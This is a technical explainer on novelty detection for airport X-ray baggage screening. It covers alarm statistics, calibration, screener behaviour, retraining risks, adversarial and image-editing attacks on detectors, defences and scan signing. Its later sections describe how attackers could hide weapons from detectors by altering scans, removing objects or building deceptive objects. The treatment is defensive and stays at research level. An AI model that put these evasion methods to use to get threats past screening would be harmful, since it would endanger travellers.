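| False alarms per million bags | About 50,000 | About 1,000 |
| Genuine alarms | 1 in about 5,300 | 1 in about 170 |
| False alarms per hour | 90 | 1.8 |

If opening and repacking a bag takes three minutes, each hour of scanning creates four and a half hours of work with the sensitive detector and about five minutes with the strict one. The sensitive detector catches 3.5 more threats per million bags but also raises 49,000 more false alarms, or 14,000 for each additional threat. Whether the extra detections justify the extra alarms depends on the threat and on the staff available, so the question can't be settled statistically.

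Statisticians often control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Bates and colleagues proved that the standard Benjamini-Hochberg method controls this rate on average when used with conformal p-values. The method sorts the p-values of m bags and flags the k smallest, where k is the largest number for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m, and q is the tolerated share of false alarms. To flag ten bags in a million with q = 50%, the tenth smallest p-value must be at most 0.000005, which requires at least 199,999 calibration scans. The method is better suited to a later audit than to live screening, because it needs the whole batch of scores before it flags anything, and by then the passengers have left. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the same p-values to derive upper bounds on the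 share of false alarms, which also suit an audit better.

### A high AUROC without a usable threshold

The AUROC averages the detection rate over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%. Rates up to 0.1%, where the strict detector operates, make up a thousandth of that range, so a detector can detect nothing at those rates and still have an excellent AUROC.

Suppose 1% of ordinary bags, such as very densely packed suitcases, score above every stun gun, and the other 99% score below them all. A random stun gun then outscores a random ordinary bag 99% of the time, so the AUROC is 99%. But any threshold that flags fewer than 1% of ordinary bags catches no stun guns. This detector is useless to an operator who can handle only two alarms an hour from each scanner, because catching any stun guns means accepting 18 false alarms an hour.

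Dietterich's slides give a milder real example, in which a Mahalanobis score separated CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 93.9%. When the detector classified 95% of one group correctly, it classified only 54.5% of the other correctly. As with FPR95, conventions differ on which group the 95% refers to, so either 45.5% of the house numbers passed at a 5% false-alarm rate, or 45.5% of the familiar photographs raised an alarm at a 95% detection rate.

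### Combining the novelty alarm with the existing alarm

Most scanners that get a novelty detector will already have an alarm for known prohibited items. The table shows what happens when the operator combines the two alarms, if each has the assumed rates and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Known weapons flagged | Unseen threats flagged | Ordinary bags flagged | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
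| Existing alarm alone | 90% | 10% | 4% | 72 |
| Novelty alarm alone | 1% | 60% | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| Flag on either | 90.1% | 64% | 4.1% | 74 |
| Flag only on both | 0.9% | 6% | 0.004% | 0.07 |

Flagging a bag only when both alarms go off nearly eliminates false alarms, but it misses most of the unseen threats, because the existing alarm seldom detects them. It also misses known weapons, which should have low novelty scores. Flagging a bag when either alarm goes off keeps both kinds of detection but adds the novelty detector's false alarms to the existing ones. The total number of false alarms will usually be a little lower than the table shows, because a densely packed bag may trigger both alarms.

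The operator can control the extra workload directly by calibrating on ordinary bags that the existing alarm has cleared. The conformal p-value then applies to cleared bags, and t is the share of them that the novelty detector adds to the queue. The two alarms should look different on the screen so that the officer knows which kind of search to make.

### How people search for rare targets

An alarm helps only if the officer acts on it, and people are poor at finding things they rarely encounter. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a later experiment with realistic X-ray images of baggage, Wolfe's group measured miss rates of 20% when half the bags contained a target and 46%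 when only 2% did. According to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who expect few targets look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that trained professionals also miss rare targets. In the study, described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, officers examined five sets of bags, with many weapons in the fourth set and few in the others. They were better at finding weapons in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

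Rarer targets seem to be even harder to detect. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from the smartphone game Airport Scanner and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. The players were not professionals, but the game provided enough trials to study such low frequencies, which no laboratory could collect.

A novelty alarm makes threats more common among the bags an officer examines closely. With the strict detector, about 0.6% of flagged bags contain an unseen threat, roughly 600 times the 0.001% among all bags. That is still below the 1% at which Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of the tools. With the sensitive detector, the share is only 0.02%.

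### How screeners respond to false alarms

Screeners who get many false alarms start to ignore alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) measured it with 122 airport screeners on a simulated X-ray task in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*. The screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives, and a simulated detector drew red frames around possible explosives. *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, the research centre that ran the study, gives the results for three versions of the detector. Compliance is the share of alarms after which the screener reported a threat.

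| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that were genuine | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners' compliance closely followed the share of alarms that were genuine. With the first version, they ignored about half of the correct alarms for bare explosives, so they caught fewer of these than the detector would have caught alone. They complied more often with correct alarms than with false ones, and they cleared most of the false ones. But bare explosives often look like a harmless organic mass, and screeners had little confidence in their judgement of them. An officer looking at an unfamiliar kind of object is in a similar position.

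The experiment's alarms were also far more likely to be genuine than a novelty detector's can be. At 10 threats in a million bags, the first version would produce one genuine alarm in about 23,000. When fewer than half of alarms are genuine, CASRA recommends giving screeners clear instructions to send every flagged bag to a second search. For half of its alarms to be genuine, a novelty detector that catches 60% of unseen threats would need a false-alarm rate no higher than 6 in a million, so the recommendation applies to any realistic novelty detector.

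Alarms can also draw attention away from a threat elsewhere in the bag. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) analysed results from 99 of the 112 screeners they tested, each of whom examined 534 bags. The simulated explosives detector gave every screener 48 correct alarms and 32 incorrect ones. For one group, all the incorrect alarms were on harmless bags. For the other two, some or all of them were on bags that contained a gun or knife outside the area framed by the alarm. These two groups' detection rate for knives was about eight percentage points lower than the first group's, while the effect on guns was less clear. A novelty alarm that frames a beekeeper's smoker could similarly cause an officer to miss a knife in the same bag. About a quarter of the test bags contained a threat, and Huegli and colleagues expect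 a larger effect in real work, where threats are much rarer.

It is less clear how much information the alarm should display. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared a plain "danger" or "safe" message with one that added two levels for uncertain cases. When the system was right 90% of the time, participants were better at telling dangerous from safe images with the plain message, and with the four-level message they did worse than the system alone. At 70% and 80%, the difference between the messages was not significant. The study tested only 18 students, six at each level of reliability, which is too few to base the choice of display on.

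These findings support searching every flagged bag, a stricter rule than the earlier specification, which had the officer examine the flagged scan and open the bag only if an object remained unidentified. Under the stricter rule, officers can't dismiss an alarm because of the cry-wolf effect or a wrong guess on screen. CASRA cites computer simulations in which lanes could send 5% of bags to a second search without additional staff. Existing alarms may already use that capacity, but the strict detector adds only about two bags an hour. The officer should still examine the whole image for known weapons.

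### Monitoring after installation

A scanner that runs for ten hours a day handles 18,000 bags, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% should give about 18 alarms. If the alarms are independent, the count will be 8 or lower, or 30 or higher, on about one normal day in 77. A count this low or this high is a reason to examine the machine, though an airport with ten scanners should expect one by chance roughly every eight days. A low count matters as much as a high one, because a change that lowers all the scores would hide threats without causing complaints. A shift in every lane at once suggests that the luggage has changed, as it might at the start of the ski season.

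The average p-value can show a gradual change sooner than the alarm count, because every bag contributes to it. The average should be about 0.5 for familiar bags. Over an hour's 1,800 bags, chance moves it by about 0.007. Chance variation in a calibration set of 999 scans also shifts the average, by about 0.009, and scanning more bags does not reduce this error. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that all the p-values depend on the same calibration set, so an unrepresentative set shifts them together.

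Ignoring this dependence between p-values leads to healthy machines being flagged as faulty. Fisher's test, a common way to combine p-values, assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues calculated that with three times as many new scans as calibration scans, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time. A lane with 1,000 calibration scans reaches that ratio after 100 minutes. Adjusting the test's critical value corrects the error, and a larger calibration set reduces it.

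Confirmed finds are a poor measure of whether the detector still works. At the assumed prevalence, the strict detector finds one unseen threat in about 93 hours of scanning, so a week without a find is not unusual. Threats that pass without an alarm never enter the records. Operators therefore need test objects. Many airports already use threat image projection, which inserts stored images of weapons into scans of real bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this method makes targets more frequent, gives screeners feedback and measures their performance. To test a novelty detector, staff should also pack real objects of kinds absent from the training scans, since the detector may respond to traces of the image insertion rather than to the object itself. They should exclude all test scans from the alarm counts.

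Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, list biased sampling, changing environments, changes in the measuring system and new classes as reasons why data drift from the training set, and note that nobody has definitively established the best way to detect such shifts in complex real-world data. It is sensible to recalibrate the threshold after any planned change to a scanner's hardware or software, after a lasting change in luggage, and whenever the false-alarm rate stays outside its limits for a known, harmless reason. If the reason is unknown, the technician should find it first, because recalibrating on scans from a faulty machine would stop the alarms without fixing the fault. Staff should run the test objects again after each recalibration, because a threshold that restores the false-alarm rate may have lowered the detection rate.

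### Retraining on flagged scans

Flagged scans are useful training data because they show what is unfamiliar to the network, but they are also the scans most likely to contain unseen threats. Suppose the strict detector flags 1,006 bags in a million, six of them with threats, and officers wrongly clear three of the six on screen. If all the cleared scans are added to the class "clear", the next network will be trained on three threats labelled as harmless. It may then give similar threats a low novelty score, which makes another wrong clearance more likely. An attacker could exploit this by repeatedly sending harmless objects built to resemble a planned weapon.

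The effect can be severe. Balachandran's document detector performed far below chance on memos until he removed them from its training data. He did not retrain it repeatedly, so it is unknown how quickly a scanner would degrade this way.

The calibration set has the same weakness. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that unfamiliar items in the calibration set usually raise the p-values of later unfamiliar items, so fewer of them are detected. With 999 calibration scans and t = 0.001, a single unnoticed stun gun with a score of 0.9 prevents alarms for all later bags that score 0.9 or less. With 9,999 scans and the same t, it would take ten such stun guns.

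The calibration set should come from a random sample of all bags, which staff open and search whether or not the detector flagged them. Excluding every flagged scan would set the threshold too low. If staff removed the highest-scoring 1% of ordinary bags, similar bags would keep arriving and would all exceed the new threshold, so a target false-alarm rate of 0.1% would give a real rate of about 1.1%.

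A flagged scan should be added to the "clear" training class only after a physical search finds no threat, not after a look at the screen. Before putting a retrained network into service, the operator should compare its scores with the old network's on a fixed set of test objects that is never used for training or calibration. If the scores for a kind of threat have fallen relative to those for ordinary bags, staff should keep using the old network and check the newly added scans for that kind of threat.

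## Whether novelty detectors catch manipulated images

An attacker can get a weapon past the scanner without corrupting the training data. Someone with access to the scanner's computers could alter the scan of a single bag with small changes computed to mislead the network, add or remove an object, or replace the whole scan with a synthetic image. A passenger without such access can still build a weapon that looks harmless on an X-ray. Compression and other routine processing also change image files. In all these cases, the novelty score rises only if the image looks unfamiliar to the network, which an attacker hiding a weapon wants to avoid.

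### Adversarial examples

In an adversarial example, the alterations that mislead the network are often too small for a person to notice. They work because their effects on a logit add up across the image. Suppose a scan has 100,000 pixels with brightness levels from 0 to 255, and changing a pixel by one level shifts the logit for "clear" by 0.0001 on average. If every pixel changes by one level in the direction that raises the logit, the total shift is 10. This is more than enough to get the earlier knife bag through without a search, since its logits were 4.0 for "knife" and 0.5 for "clear".

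The same kind of change can mislead a novelty detector in two ways, which *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) calls false familiarity and false novelty. In false familiarity, an unfamiliar image gets a low novelty score, which in baggage screening lets the stun gun pass. In false novelty, a familiar image gets a high score, which causes needless alarms. An attacker might use these alarms to keep officers busy or to make them distrust the detector.

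Enevoldsen and colleagues measured both effects on small photographs, with 20 familiar classes and 180 unfamiliar ones. They used the maximum-logit score and assumed the attacker had a copy of the network. The figures are AUROCs.

| Altered images | No attack | One-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar ones, to look familiar | 83% | 12% | 1% |
| Familiar ones, to look unfamiliar | 83% | 34% | 6% |

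Unfamiliar images altered by the stronger attack had lower novelty scores than random familiar images in 99 of 100 pairs. The experiment covered only one dataset and one small network, but the result agrees with Dietterich and Guyer's prediction that an attacker could very easily raise at least one logit and so hide a new object.

These attacks were "informed", meaning that the attacker knew which images were unfamiliar, as a person hiding a stun gun does. In another test, Enevoldsen and colleagues altered all the images to look familiar, and the AUROC fell much less because the familiar images moved in the same direction. But with large enough changes, the typical altered image looked more familiar than 99% of the original images, so a threshold set on unaltered scans would miss most of the altered unfamiliar ones.

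Using an image's reaction to an attack as a novelty score gave an AUROC of 81%, slightly below the 83% for maximum logit. The two scores were so closely related that the reaction seemed to add little information.

### Attacks aimed only at the classifier

An attacker may not know that a novelty detector is present and may try only to change the classifier's label. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 16 post-hoc detectors would flag images altered in this way. The table gives AUROCs for seven of the detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the altered images counted as unfamiliar. The one-step and iterative attacks could change each pixel by up to 4 levels. The regional attack could change the pixels in a 60-by-60 square by any amount.

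| Score | One-step attack | Iterative attack | Smallest-change attack | Regional attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 70.5% | 4.1% | 60.8% | 22.2% |
| Maximum logit | 74.2% | 0.1% | 63.4% | 10.7% |
| Energy | 74.4% | 0.1% | 63.8% | 10.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 68.4% | 55.7% | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| ViM | 71.3% | 5.2% | 59.9% | 24.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 52.9% | >99.9% | 49.2% | 90.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 73.3% | 95.2% | 65.1% | 51.0% |

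Lorenz and colleagues judged all 16 detectors inadequate, although the two Mahalanobis scores worked against some attacks. The iterative attack raised the logit of a wrong class so much that the altered images appeared more familiar than genuine ones on the output scores. An operator could add a second threshold to flag suspiciously low novelty scores, but an attacker could then make a smaller change. Against the attack designed to make the smallest change that succeeds, no score in the table exceeded 65.1%.

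The Mahalanobis results probably reflect where this particular attack happened to move the feature vectors, since the attack was not designed to keep the Mahalanobis distance small. In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) attacked the novelty score itself. On an ordinary classifier with CIFAR-10 as familiar and CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar, their attacks lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from 88.5% to 4.3%.

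### Tramèr's theorem

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting altered images and classifying them correctly are closely linked tasks. The theorem concerns a classifier that can also reject an image. Suppose it labels a knife scan correctly and, for every version altered by up to 8 levels per pixel, either rejects the image or still labels it "knife". It can then be turned into a classifier that never rejects an image and correctly labels every version altered by up to 4 levels per pixel.

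The new classifier works as follows:

1. Give the altered scan to the original classifier, and use its label if it accepts the scan.
2. If it rejects the scan, search all images within 4 levels of the altered scan for one that it accepts, and use that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because the original classifier accepts the unaltered knife scan, which is within 4 levels of the altered one. Any other image the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the unaltered scan. The original classifier never accepts a wrong label within that distance, so the answer must be "knife".

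Conversely, a classifier that is correct for changes of up to 4 levels can be turned into a detector that works for changes of up to 8 levels, by rejecting any image within 4 levels of one that the classifier labels differently. The option to reject therefore at most doubles the size of change that a system can withstand.

The theorem is limited because the search in the second step would take an impractical amount of computation with a deep network. A practical detector could therefore exist without a practical classifier of matching strength. Tramèr doubts that this helps detectors much, since the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by training data than by computing power, and his construction needs no additional data.

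He used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. For example, the paper that introduced the Mahalanobis score reported detection results that imply a classifier with at least 81% accuracy against changes of 10 levels, while the best known classifier reached 59%. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only on fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, and other researchers later broke several of them.

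The theorem applies to familiar images altered to change their class, such as a knife scan altered so that the network classifies it as "clear". It does not directly cover a stun gun altered to look familiar, because no familiar label is correct for it. It also does not cover attacks confined to one region, because the number of adjoining pixels changed is not a distance of the kind the proof requires.

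### Adversarial training with unfamiliar examples

The most established defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images. ALOE, ATOM, ATD and RODEO combine it with outlier exposure, so the network also trains on altered outliers. The loss has the same two parts as in ordinary outlier exposure, but each image contributes the largest loss that any permitted change to its pixels can cause.

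This training labels altered scans the same way as the originals, so a knife still counts as familiar and a stun gun as unfamiliar. A successful defence therefore keeps the alteration from affecting the novelty score. This helps the detector find the stun gun, but it doesn't reveal that someone has tampered with the file.

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) presents SaGD, a method that does not need outliers. SaGD trains on altered familiar images and pulls each class into a compact group. It also favours weights for which small adjustments hardly change the loss, because adversarial training otherwise tends to produce steep, irregular losses that are hard to minimise. It then uses a nearest-neighbour novelty score.

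SaGD's protection weakens as the changes to an image grow. When Li, Chang and Chen doubled the permitted change from 8 to 16 levels, its AUROC fell by 6.7 points and its FPR95 doubled. They also found that training on one kind of altered image can protect against that kind but not others.

### Stabilized embeddings

AROS, the method of Mirzaei and Mathis, is designed to undo the effect of an alteration inside the network. It starts with a network trained on altered familiar images and fits a Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class. It then samples vectors from the sparse outer parts of these Gaussians as artificial unfamiliar examples, so it requires no outlier images. A further layer moves every feature vector z according to the differential equation dz/dt = h(z). Training shapes h so that familiar and unfamiliar vectors settle at separate stable points and small displacements around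 those points shrink over time.

In a one-number example, a value z follows the equation dz/dt = z − z³, so every positive starting value moves towards 1, which stands for "unfamiliar", and every negative one towards −1, which stands for "familiar". If a stun gun scan starts at 0.3 and an attacker moves it to 0.1, it still ends at 1, but if the attacker moves it to −0.1, it ends at −1 and the detector accepts it. Stability therefore removes the effect of small displacements but reinforces the error once a displacement crosses zero.

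The theory guarantees recovery from sufficiently small displacements around a stable point. It doesn't establish how many brightness levels an image can change by, and training only encourages the required conditions, so robustness has to be tested experimentally. With CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, AROS had an AUROC of 80.1% under attack. This fell to 17.6% when Mirzaei and Mathis removed the stability terms from the loss, and to 56.7% when they trained the first network only on unaltered images.

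Another test used brain scans, with some classes held out as unfamiliar. The familiar and unfamiliar images came from one collection, as they would in baggage screening. Under attack, AROS fell from 80.9% to 61.7% and ATD from 68.3% to 33.9%, so the best result under attack was not far above chance.

### Smoothing the score

Adversarial training means retraining the network, which a scanner's vendor may not allow. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) propose a post-hoc defence called ROSS. It adds random noise to 25 copies of the image, scores each copy with an existing detector, and takes the median score. If the image looks fairly familiar and the 25 scores are close together, ROSS lowers its novelty score further, because the scores of unfamiliar images tended to vary more.

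On CIFAR-10, adding more noise improved detection under attack, up to a point, but worsened it when there was no attack. Low noise gave an AUROC of 91.2% without an attack but only 18.9% when the attacker changed unfamiliar images by up to 8 levels. The setting that Stoica and colleagues chose gave 84.7% and 54.3%. Still more noise reduced both figures, to 58.8% and 50.5%. The defence takes 11.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 9.6 for the softmax score alone. The difference is small because a graphics processor can handle the copies together.

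### Clean and attacked scores

The table compares the defences, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and changes of up to 8 levels. The figures are AUROCs.

| Defence | Unfamiliar images | Clean | Attacked | Was the attack designed against the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, Mahalanobis score | CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 4.3% | Aimed at the novelty score |
| ATOM | CIFAR-100 | 94.2% | 1.6% | Yes, aimed at its novelty score |
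| ALOE | CIFAR-100 | 78.8% | 16.1% | Yes, aimed at its novelty score |
| ATD | CIFAR-100 | 82.0% | 37.1% | Yes, aimed at its novelty score |
| RODEO | CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 37.8% | Yes, aimed at its novelty score |
| AROS | CIFAR-100 | 88.2% | 80.1% | Yes, in its designers' own test |
| SaGD | Six other datasets | 95.8% | 94.7% | Standard attacks from a software toolbox |
| ROSS | Six other datasets | 84.7% | 54.3% to 56.9% | Aimed at the score before smoothing |

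The figures for SaGD and AROS are not comparable. SaGD's test sets include the resized LSUN images that Zhang and colleagues exclude from OpenOOD as too easy, and its attacks ran for 10 steps, compared with 1,000 in the AROS test. ATOM had an AUROC of 72.6% under the iterative attack in the SaGD study, but Mirzaei and Mathis measured 1.0% for it on LSUN scenes, so an easier dataset alone does not explain the difference. SaGD might also do much worse against an attack aimed at its own novelty score.

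AROS has the strongest evidence in the table. Its AUROC was 76.4% under an attack that adapts its settings to the target. But its designers ran these tests themselves, and many earlier defences looked good until other researchers attacked them.

Stoica and colleagues also ran a small test of an attack on ROSS's smoothed score, using five noisy copies and changes of up to 4 levels. This attack was weaker than the one on the underlying score. Attacks without access to the network's internals could not reliably defeat ROSS with changes of up to 8 levels. But ROSS's AUROC of about 55% under the main attack is too close to chance to protect a scanner.

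### Certified bounds

A certified bound proves that no change up to a given size can alter the verdict on a particular image, which removes the doubt about stronger attacks. Tramèr compares two certified systems for CIFAR-10. One, a classifier, is provably correct on 39% of test images for changes of up to 4 levels. The other can reject images, and for 37% of test images it provably either rejects or correctly labels each version altered by up to 8 levels. The percentages are nearly equal at twice the distance, as one would expect from the theorem. The remaining images have no guarantee, though they are not necessarily vulnerable.

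Both systems certify familiar images, but an operator would most want a certificate that a stun gun's score stays above the alarm threshold. Median smoothing can provide one in principle. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the alteration has length r (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). The new median then lies between the percentiles Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) of the original noisy scores, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For r = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the 16th percentile of a stun gun's scores is above the threshold, no alteration of that length can bring its median score below the threshold.

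The guarantee covers only tiny changes. Changing each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 numbers by 8 levels, on a scale where 255 levels equal 1, gives a total change of length √3072 × 8/255, or 1.74. With σ = 0.1, that is more than 17 standard deviations, and the two percentiles are practically 0 and 100. ROSS uses noise of this size and makes no certified claim. For r to equal σ, each number would have to change by less than half a level. An X-ray scan has many more pixels, so the permitted change to each is even smaller.

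### Edited and synthetic scans

An attacker who can write to the file can remove the stun gun from the scan instead of computing subtle changes. The edited scan looks like an ordinary bag, so there is no reason to expect a high novelty score. Removing a tumour from a CT scan would be the medical equivalent. The defences above were tested on small changes across whole photographs, so their results do not indicate how well they would detect edits like these.

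An edit can erase an object from an X-ray image and recover what it overlapped because the rays pass through every layer. Suppose a detector element would count 10,000 photons with nothing in the way, a laptop lets through 40% of the photons that reach it, and a stun gun lets through 50%. Where the two overlap, the count is 10,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2,000. Doubling it to 4,000 gives the correct value for the laptop alone.

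The edited patch would still have the wrong amount of noise. Photon counts vary randomly by about the square root of the count, which is 45 for a count of 2,000. Doubling the count in an edit also doubles the variation to 89, while a genuine count of 4,000 varies by only 63, so the edited patch is about 41% too noisy. A classifier's feature vector is unlikely to represent this difference, because noise doesn't help separate knives from scissors, and averaging over the whole image would dilute the signal.

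If an attacker instead pastes a stun gun into a harmless scan, perhaps to get a passenger searched, the novelty score may rise just as it would for a real stun gun. The object would cause the rise, not the edit, so the network would simply label a pasted knife "knife".

A wholly synthetic scan of a harmless bag should also get a low novelty score if the generator imitates real luggage well. A poor imitation might be flagged, but the attacker can generate many scans and keep a convincing one. Substituting an old, genuine scan of another bag is even easier, and that scan contains nothing unfamiliar.

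### Compression and other ordinary processing

Routine processing can change the novelty score more than a skilful edit does. Mirzaei and Mathis applied 15 common kinds of degradation to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. JPEG compression lowered the AUROC of VOS, a detector with no defence against attacks, from 87.9% to 74.4%, and that of AROS from 88.2% to 82.5%. Random noise lowered the AUROC of VOS to 56.2%, but that of AROS only to 84.3%.

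The familiar and unfamiliar images were both degraded, so these results measure how much harder the two became to tell apart. If an operator sets the threshold using uncompressed scans, compression may also raise the scores of ordinary bags and cause many false alarms. The operator can avoid this by calibrating on files that have gone through the same processing as the scans being checked. A change in the score after a software update is then more likely to come from a wrong setting than from an attack.

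### Objects built to deceive

A passenger without access to the image file can still shape or pack an object so that its X-ray image misleads the network. The regional attack in the study by Lorenz and colleagues is a rough digital equivalent, since it changes only one part of the image. The altered images usually ranked as more familiar than genuine ones on the output scores, but not on the Mahalanobis score, which the attack was not designed to defeat.

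A real object is harder to design than a digital patch because it can only absorb or scatter X-rays, and it has to work at whatever angle the bag is scanned, with other items above and below it. An attacker with access to a similar scanner can compensate by testing objects in advance. A crude disguise could raise the novelty score by leaving a strange shape on the screen, but a good one would lower it.

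### Forensic detectors

A forensic detector examines how an image was made rather than what it shows. It can look for the noise mismatch left by editing a stun gun out of a scan, for duplicated patches, or for traces of repeated compression. It can be trained on genuine and manipulated scans, but it may then learn to detect only the editing tools used in its training set, just as outlier exposure works best on novelty that resembles its training outliers.

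The alternative is to train only on genuine scans and flag any departure from their noise and texture. This is also novelty detection, but with features chosen to reveal manipulation. It is better suited to scanners than to photographs from the web, because an airport has a few known machines and can collect genuine scans from each. Its threshold can come from a calibration set, as before.

A forensic detector would also raise alarms for new compression settings and faulty sensors. A density model is a risky choice because it could score a synthetic scan as more probable than a real one if the synthetic scan is smoother. An attacker who has the detector can also adjust an edit until it passes. Adding the missing noise to a pasted object is simple, but removing the excess noise left by erasing an object tends to blur fine detail. An alarm is useful evidence of tampering, but the absence of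 one does not prove that a file is genuine.

### Signing the scan

With a digital signature, a system can detect manipulation without having to recognise it in the image. The scanner computes a cryptographic hash of the file and signs it with a secret key stored in the machine. The computer that runs the classifier checks the signature with the matching public key. Unlike the perceptual hash in Apple's design, a cryptographic hash changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. An attacker without the secret key cannot in practice produce a valid signature for an edited or synthetic scan, however realistic it looks.

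The signature should also cover the bag's number, the time and the machine's identity. Otherwise an attacker could reuse an old scan of a harmless bag with its valid signature. Compressing the file invalidates the signature just as tampering does, so the scanner should sign the original file. Any approved program that converts the file should check that signature and then sign its own output.

Checking a signature requires no threshold and involves no trade-off between missed edits and false alarms. But it depends on the secret key and on the software that runs before signing and after checking. If an attacker controls the scanner, the scanner will sign a false image. A signature also can't protect against a deceptive object, such as a disguised stun gun, because the scan of it is genuine. That case calls for a second view from another angle or a physical search.

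| Manipulation | Expected value of a novelty score | Better check |
|---|---|---|
| Small computed changes to hide a weapon | Very low if the attacker can target the score | Signature on the original file, with a robust detector as a second layer |
| Small computed changes to cause alarms | High score, but misleading about the bag | Signature, then a new scan |
| Object inserted into the file | Depends on whether the object is familiar | Signature, forensic detector, new scan |
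| Object removed from the file | Low | Signature, forensic noise check, new scan |
| Wholly synthetic scan | Low if the imitation is good | Signature, forensic detector |
| Old scan reused for another bag | None | Signature that covers bag number and time |
| Physical object built to deceive | Uncertain, and low for a good disguise | Second viewing angle, physical search |
| Compression or other routine processing | May raise false alarms | Fixed settings, processing log, recalibration |

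## Evidence from X-ray baggage scanners

Almost all the detection rates reported so far come from photographs of animals, vehicles and everyday objects. Far fewer researchers have tested novelty detectors on baggage scans, which differ from photographs in ways that affect any novelty score.

### How a scan differs from a photograph

In a photograph, a nearby object hides whatever is behind it, but in an X-ray scan both objects show, and the fractions of the beam they let through multiply. The laptop and stun gun from the earlier editing example, which let through 40% and 50% of the beam, together let through 20%. Taking negative logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the laptop's 0.92 and the stun gun's 0.69 sum to 1.61 where they overlap. Two familiar objects can therefore overlap to produce a shape and shade that no training scan contained.

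*Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) explains that scanners in service typically measure absorption at more than one X-ray energy, and that software uses a look-up table to assign a colour to each type of material. The software can recognise a material at any thickness because the ratio of its absorption at two energies stays the same. Suppose a plastic sheet has logarithmic values of 0.50 at the low energy and 0.40 at the high one, a ratio of 1.25. Two such sheets give 1.00 and 0.80, which is the same ratio. A steel plate with values of 1.80 and 0.90 has a ratio of 2. Where one sheet covers the plate, the values add up to 2.30 and 1.30, and the ratio of 1.77 matches neither material. Overlap can therefore produce an unfamiliar colour as well as an unfamiliar shape. If a manufacturer uses a different look-up table, the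 colours of everything in the bag also change.

Even the items that detectors are trained to find are hard to detect in X-ray baggage images. In *Seeing Through the Data*, Isaac-Medina, Yucer and colleagues trained six object detectors on three public datasets and found that the items they missed were smaller than usual. On the PIDray dataset, the best detector had a mean average precision, a combined measure of precision and detection rate, of 90.6% on images with one prohibited item and 76.5% on images with deliberately hidden ones. On the one-item images, it scored only 50.6% for guns, compared with 98.8% for wrenches, although both classes were in the training data.

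Computed tomography (CT) scanners avoid much of the overlap by combining many views of the bag into a volume made of slices, in which the laptop and the stun gun occupy separate places. Cani and colleagues write that these machines are slower and much more expensive, so most X-ray scanners in operation still produce flat images. The studies of unseen threats described below also used flat images. Their detectors would need a new design or slice-by-slice processing to work on CT volumes, and their results may not hold there.

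### Airport systems and certification

Frankfurt Airport has prohibited-item software on more than 50 CT scanners, and Maastricht has used a self-learning system for hold baggage since July 2026. Prohibited-item software does the same job as the four-class classifier, but with more classes. Its use at a large airport suggests that recognising listed items is practical, but doesn't show whether it can detect unlisted ones.

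A "self-learning" system does not necessarily detect novelty, because its network can keep learning from new scans and still have no way to flag an object it has not yet learned.

Europe has a certification standard for such software, the Common Testing Methodology for Automated Prohibited Item Detection Systems of the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC). Isaac-Medina and colleagues describe it as possibly the first internationally recognised performance standard for object detection. A certificate is good evidence about the categories of prohibited items in the test, but not about unseen objects unless the testers withheld some categories from the developers. An operator should ask the vendor whether they did, and what the machine's false-alarm rate was during the test.

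### Learning only from harmless bags

Research on unseen threats mostly uses anomaly detectors trained only on harmless scans. Human screeners seem to benefit from a similar approach. In their survey *Towards Automatic Threat Detection*, Akcay and Breckon (2020) report that people detect threats better when they focus on recognising harmless objects than when they look for dangerous ones.

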